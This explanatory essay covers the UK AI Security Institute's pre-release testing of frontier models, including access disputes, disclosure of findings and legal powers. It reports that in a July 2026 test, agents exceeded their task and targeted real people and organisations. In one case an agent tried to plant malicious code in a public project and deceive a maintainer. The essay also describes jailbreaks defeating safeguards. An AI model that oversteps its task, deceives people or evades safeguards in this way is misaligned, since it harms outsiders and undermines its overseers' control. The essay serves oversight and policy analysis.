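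Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are identical apart from their safeguards, yet they behave very differently on cyber tasks. Capability results from a proxy may therefore apply to the final model even when safeguard results do not. A tester should ask the developer what has changed in the model and its filters since the proxy, and spend the final days testing those changes. A longer testing window may leave more to recheck, because developers often keep working on the model while outsiders test it.

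### When access is withdrawn

AISI has no legal power to insist on any of this. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a leading model, without first giving AISI access. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Similar American organisations did get access.

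On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior US official said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

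That does not fully explain the case of Mythos 5.1. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that AISI was able to test Mythos 5, even though the US government had also reviewed that model and Anthropic had restricted it to selected American organisations. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico on the request. It had written in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

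On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times ran the Reuters story as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had received no immediate comment from the administration or the companies, and did not report whether AISI then received Mythos 5.1.

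A tester that loses early access can usually test the public version on release day. In this case that would have helped very little with cyber risks, because the filters on the public version, Fable 5.1, would have sent most of AISI's hacking tasks to Opus 4.8 instead.

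## Security, reporting and the limits of a state tester's role

### Protecting the models and the findings

A developer will share an unreleased model without safeguards only if it trusts the tester to keep it secure. In the October 2024 post, AISI wrote that it had to protect companies' commercial secrets and knowledge of how to misuse models, bring out harmful abilities and remove safeguards. It also recognised that testers might create something more dangerous than the model they received. For example, if staff fine-tune a model on virology and build good tools for it, the result may be more useful for making a weapon than anything a criminal can get.

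AISI divided its staff into groups with different levels of access. Each group had a list of named members, who could see only what they needed for their work. This limits the damage that one careless or dishonest employee can do. AISI gave separate code names to each main developer and each pre-deployment test, so that an outsider who saw a message about a test would not learn which company was preparing to release a new model. To keep out hackers, it secured staff devices and regularly ran penetration tests, in which security experts try to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

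All these measures are aimed at people and offer little protection from the AI system under test, which is already inside. In April 2026, AISI reported on an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had placed in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software that might do harm). Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

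### The July 2026 incident

Three months later, agents under test went beyond their task and targeted real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Staff were comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. They had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the most the models could do. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive one of its maintainers. A human reviewer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

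The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not flag unusual data leaving a test system until three days later, on the morning of 28 July. Staff then responded quickly, stopping all the runs within an hour.

Of the ten runs, nine were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. Some prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, and the runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online. In some runs, though, the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went beyond its task, so the errors explain only part of the behaviour.

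None of the agents broke out of the sandbox. AISI had deliberately opened the connection so that they could download software, although it had already published tools for isolating agents and a test of whether they could escape.

AISI anticipated only part of this in its October 2024 post. It warned that testing might produce a more dangerous system, and its list of risks to test for included agents that limit human oversight. But the post's security measures are meant to prevent leaks and keep intruders out, and they do not cover a tested system that acts on the outside world. The post also lists internet access as a way to bring out a model's abilities. Allowing that access was a modest risk in 2024, when the best agents struggled with an hour's work. AISI admitted in its incident report that it had not revisited its judgement of that risk quickly enough as models improved.

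Nobody had told the agents to deceive people, but their instructions did not prohibit it. According to the AI Security Institute, it had not been clear before the incident that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend, needed such a prohibition. The institute now advises testers to limit in advance what a model is able to do, rather than rely on it to stay within bounds by choice.

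AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October it had made enough changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, to resume most testing. It had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Under the plans in the incident report, staff must now justify internet access each time, monitoring should be able to block actions as well as flag them, and extra checks should ensure that a task can be solved in the intended way. AISI described this as a first phase and also planned an independent review by METR.

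Because these controls restrict an agent's access to the internet, it may do worse in a test than it would if real attackers used it with full access. Scores from before and after the change may also not be comparable.

### Who receives the results

AISI's findings can go to the developer, the rest of government or the public. The developer needs the most technical detail, and needs it before release, while there is still time to act on it. Ministers and officials mainly need to know what models can do and how fast this is changing. The public has usually received the least information.

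The joint British and American tests of late 2024 show what a public report can contain. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, summarises the results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With specialised biology software, the model matched and sometimes exceeded human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. In most cases, the testers got past its safeguards with jailbreaks freely available online.

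OpenAI's o1 posed similar cyber risks but had some reliability problems, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. It did worse at general reasoning and coding than an older OpenAI model, apparently GPT-4o.

Both reports came out after the models had been released. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, four weeks before the report on it, and OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December, 13 days before its report. The reports could help people judge products already on sale, but came too late for anyone to object before the release.

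The finding about Claude's safeguards was fairly safe to publish because the jailbreaks were already public. The October 2024 post left open how a tester that finds new attacks can tell a developer enough to fix a weakness without revealing the full test. If AISI reports only that it got past the safeguards, the developer does not know what to repair. But if AISI hands over every prompt, the developer can train the model to refuse those prompts, and the model will do well on the next test even if slightly different wording still works. A tester could share some successful attacks, hold back similar ones, and then test the repaired model on both. If the model blocks only the attacks the developer has seen, the repair was too narrow.

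Software companies already have a routine for security flaws, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it before publishing. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this could work for AI safeguards. The comparison has limits because a patch can often remove a software flaw completely, while a close variant of a jailbreak may still work on a model that refuses the original.

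The post also left open how to tell a developer about findings that bear on national security. A government can use secret intelligence to design its tests, which is one of its advantages over private testers. But telling a developer exactly which answer was dangerous may reveal that intelligence. AISI could brief a few of the developer's employees who have security clearance, though they might be unable to explain to colleagues why a change is necessary. It could also ask for stricter filters on a whole subject without giving a reason, but those would block many harmless questions from scientists.

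Developers have documented some fixes. On 13 September 2025, AISI published an account of its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, and both companies described the results that month. Anthropic wrote that one jailbreak found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to its enforcement settings and further training of its monitoring models. These are the companies' own accounts, and they omit the details an outsider would need to check whether the fixes lasted.

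The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI's first public analysis of trends across its tests, gives some evidence that safeguards have improved. In one model, AISI's experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, a method that works on almost any harmful request in that field. In a model released six months later, they took more than seven hours. The developers were strengthening their safeguards anyway, so it is hard to know how much outside testing contributed. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

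AISI has since become more willing to publish results for named models soon after testing them. In September 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. Such results are more useful than general trends to someone choosing between products.

### Why a pass is not a certificate

AISI argues against certifying models as safe partly because a test gives only a snapshot of a model, whose tools and safeguards can change after release.

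Testers also cannot be sure they have found everything a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as lower bounds on a model's abilities. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have succeeded with a better prompt.

The same applies to safeguards. Raconteur reported on tests of 22 anonymised models, all of which were vulnerable. About 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. If each behaviour came from one attempt, about 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. At that rate, a tester who made 20 independent attempts would have about an even chance of seeing no failures.

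AISI pointed out in 2024 that risk depends partly on factors outside the AI system, so even perfect knowledge of a model would not be enough to determine how dangerous it is. A model that finds flaws in software is less dangerous if companies repair them quickly.

Testing can therefore show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. One successful attack refutes a developer's claim that its safeguards always hold and gives the developer something specific to repair. Governments also learn from repeated tests how quickly dangerous abilities are spreading, even if nobody knows the exact limits of those abilities. For these purposes, a tester does not need to find every weakness.

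Governments approve aircraft and medicines even though these also carry some risk. A supporter of certification could reasonably ask them to approve AI systems in the same way, when the evidence meets an agreed standard. But aircraft regulators can draw on decades of accident records and well-understood engineering, while AI testers are still working out how well their results predict behaviour outside the test.

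AISI has studied safety cases, one way to give more assurance without declaring a model safe. In a safety case, a developer sets out a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Test results are only part of the evidence, and critics can challenge each step of the argument.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading developers. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A level describes how thorough the audit was, which an auditor can know. Most government pre-release tests so far would probably rank near the bottom, because they last only days and rely heavily on what the developer chooses to share.

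### A tester without legal powers

The October 2024 post presents independence and freedom from conflicts of interest as strengths of outside testing. Yet AISI needs the developers' permission to do its work, which gives it a reason to avoid upsetting them. It also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

In 2024 a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused access. In autumn 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold back new models, an episode that lasted 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, concluded from it that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

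The best evidence that AISI has not become too close to the developers is that it publishes unwelcome findings about them. Its incident report named the Anthropic and OpenAI models involved, and it then published the critical results on GPT-6 Astra. But outsiders can't see whether AISI has softened or withheld other findings.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can also argue that it gets AISI deeper access than a law would. AISI was able to switch off the developers' filters in July 2026 because it was, in its own words, a "trusted testing partner". By then it was also testing the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems. A company legally obliged to cooperate may provide only what the law lists, and a list written in 2024 could easily have left out internal monitors.

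This is a good argument for keeping the partnerships but a weak one against adding legal powers. A government could set a minimum level of access by law and let AISI negotiate for the rest. Companies that cooperate now would lose little, and those that refuse would have to provide the minimum. A British law would help less if the US government told an American company to withhold a model, because the company would face conflicting demands.

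Access alone does not ensure that anyone acts on the results. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, the safeguards failed against public jailbreaks, and no agreed rule determined what Anthropic had to do about it. Capability thresholds are meant to solve this problem, but they need agreed responses as well as agreed scores. The fixes of 2025 show that findings can lead to changes even when no one is compelled to make them. They are weaker evidence that a developer would accept a more burdensome remedy, such as delaying a release by several months.

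The UK government has been reluctant to give AISI statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it planned to do so, it made no commitment and answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". That approach does little for testing before release, because a health regulator, for example, may have no reason to examine a model until a hospital wants to use it.

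The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It wanted to help the industry develop good practice, which could later inform formal technical standards.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should become less dependent on early access by taking on other work. They want it to support a British industry of private testing firms by expanding the use of its Inspect software and helping to set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that met those requirements. This would avoid the main difficulty with certifying models, since a firm's competence is much easier to check than a model's safety. But the plan would require a wider mandate from the government, and private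 testers would still need access to the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff.

MPs have taken a harder line. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI risks. These include having no statutory powers to obtain access to models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, no mandatory reporting of incidents and no power to stop dangerous activity.

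On 29 November AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, although AISI considered this highly uncertain. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), in The Straits Times, also reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

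Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and set out four principles for an international agreement. One was independent verification, in which outside experts would check whether developers manage their risks effectively. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows the prime minister adding that these experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". That would be a large change from a test lasting a few days. An expert inside a company could follow a model throughout its development, and a last-minute change would be less likely to surprise them.

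The written announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is more cautious and does not mention placing experts inside companies. In it, the Prime Minister's Office promises that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and cites another £500 million for projects including cyber defence, protecting public services and testing frontier AI. It asks developers to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can refuse.
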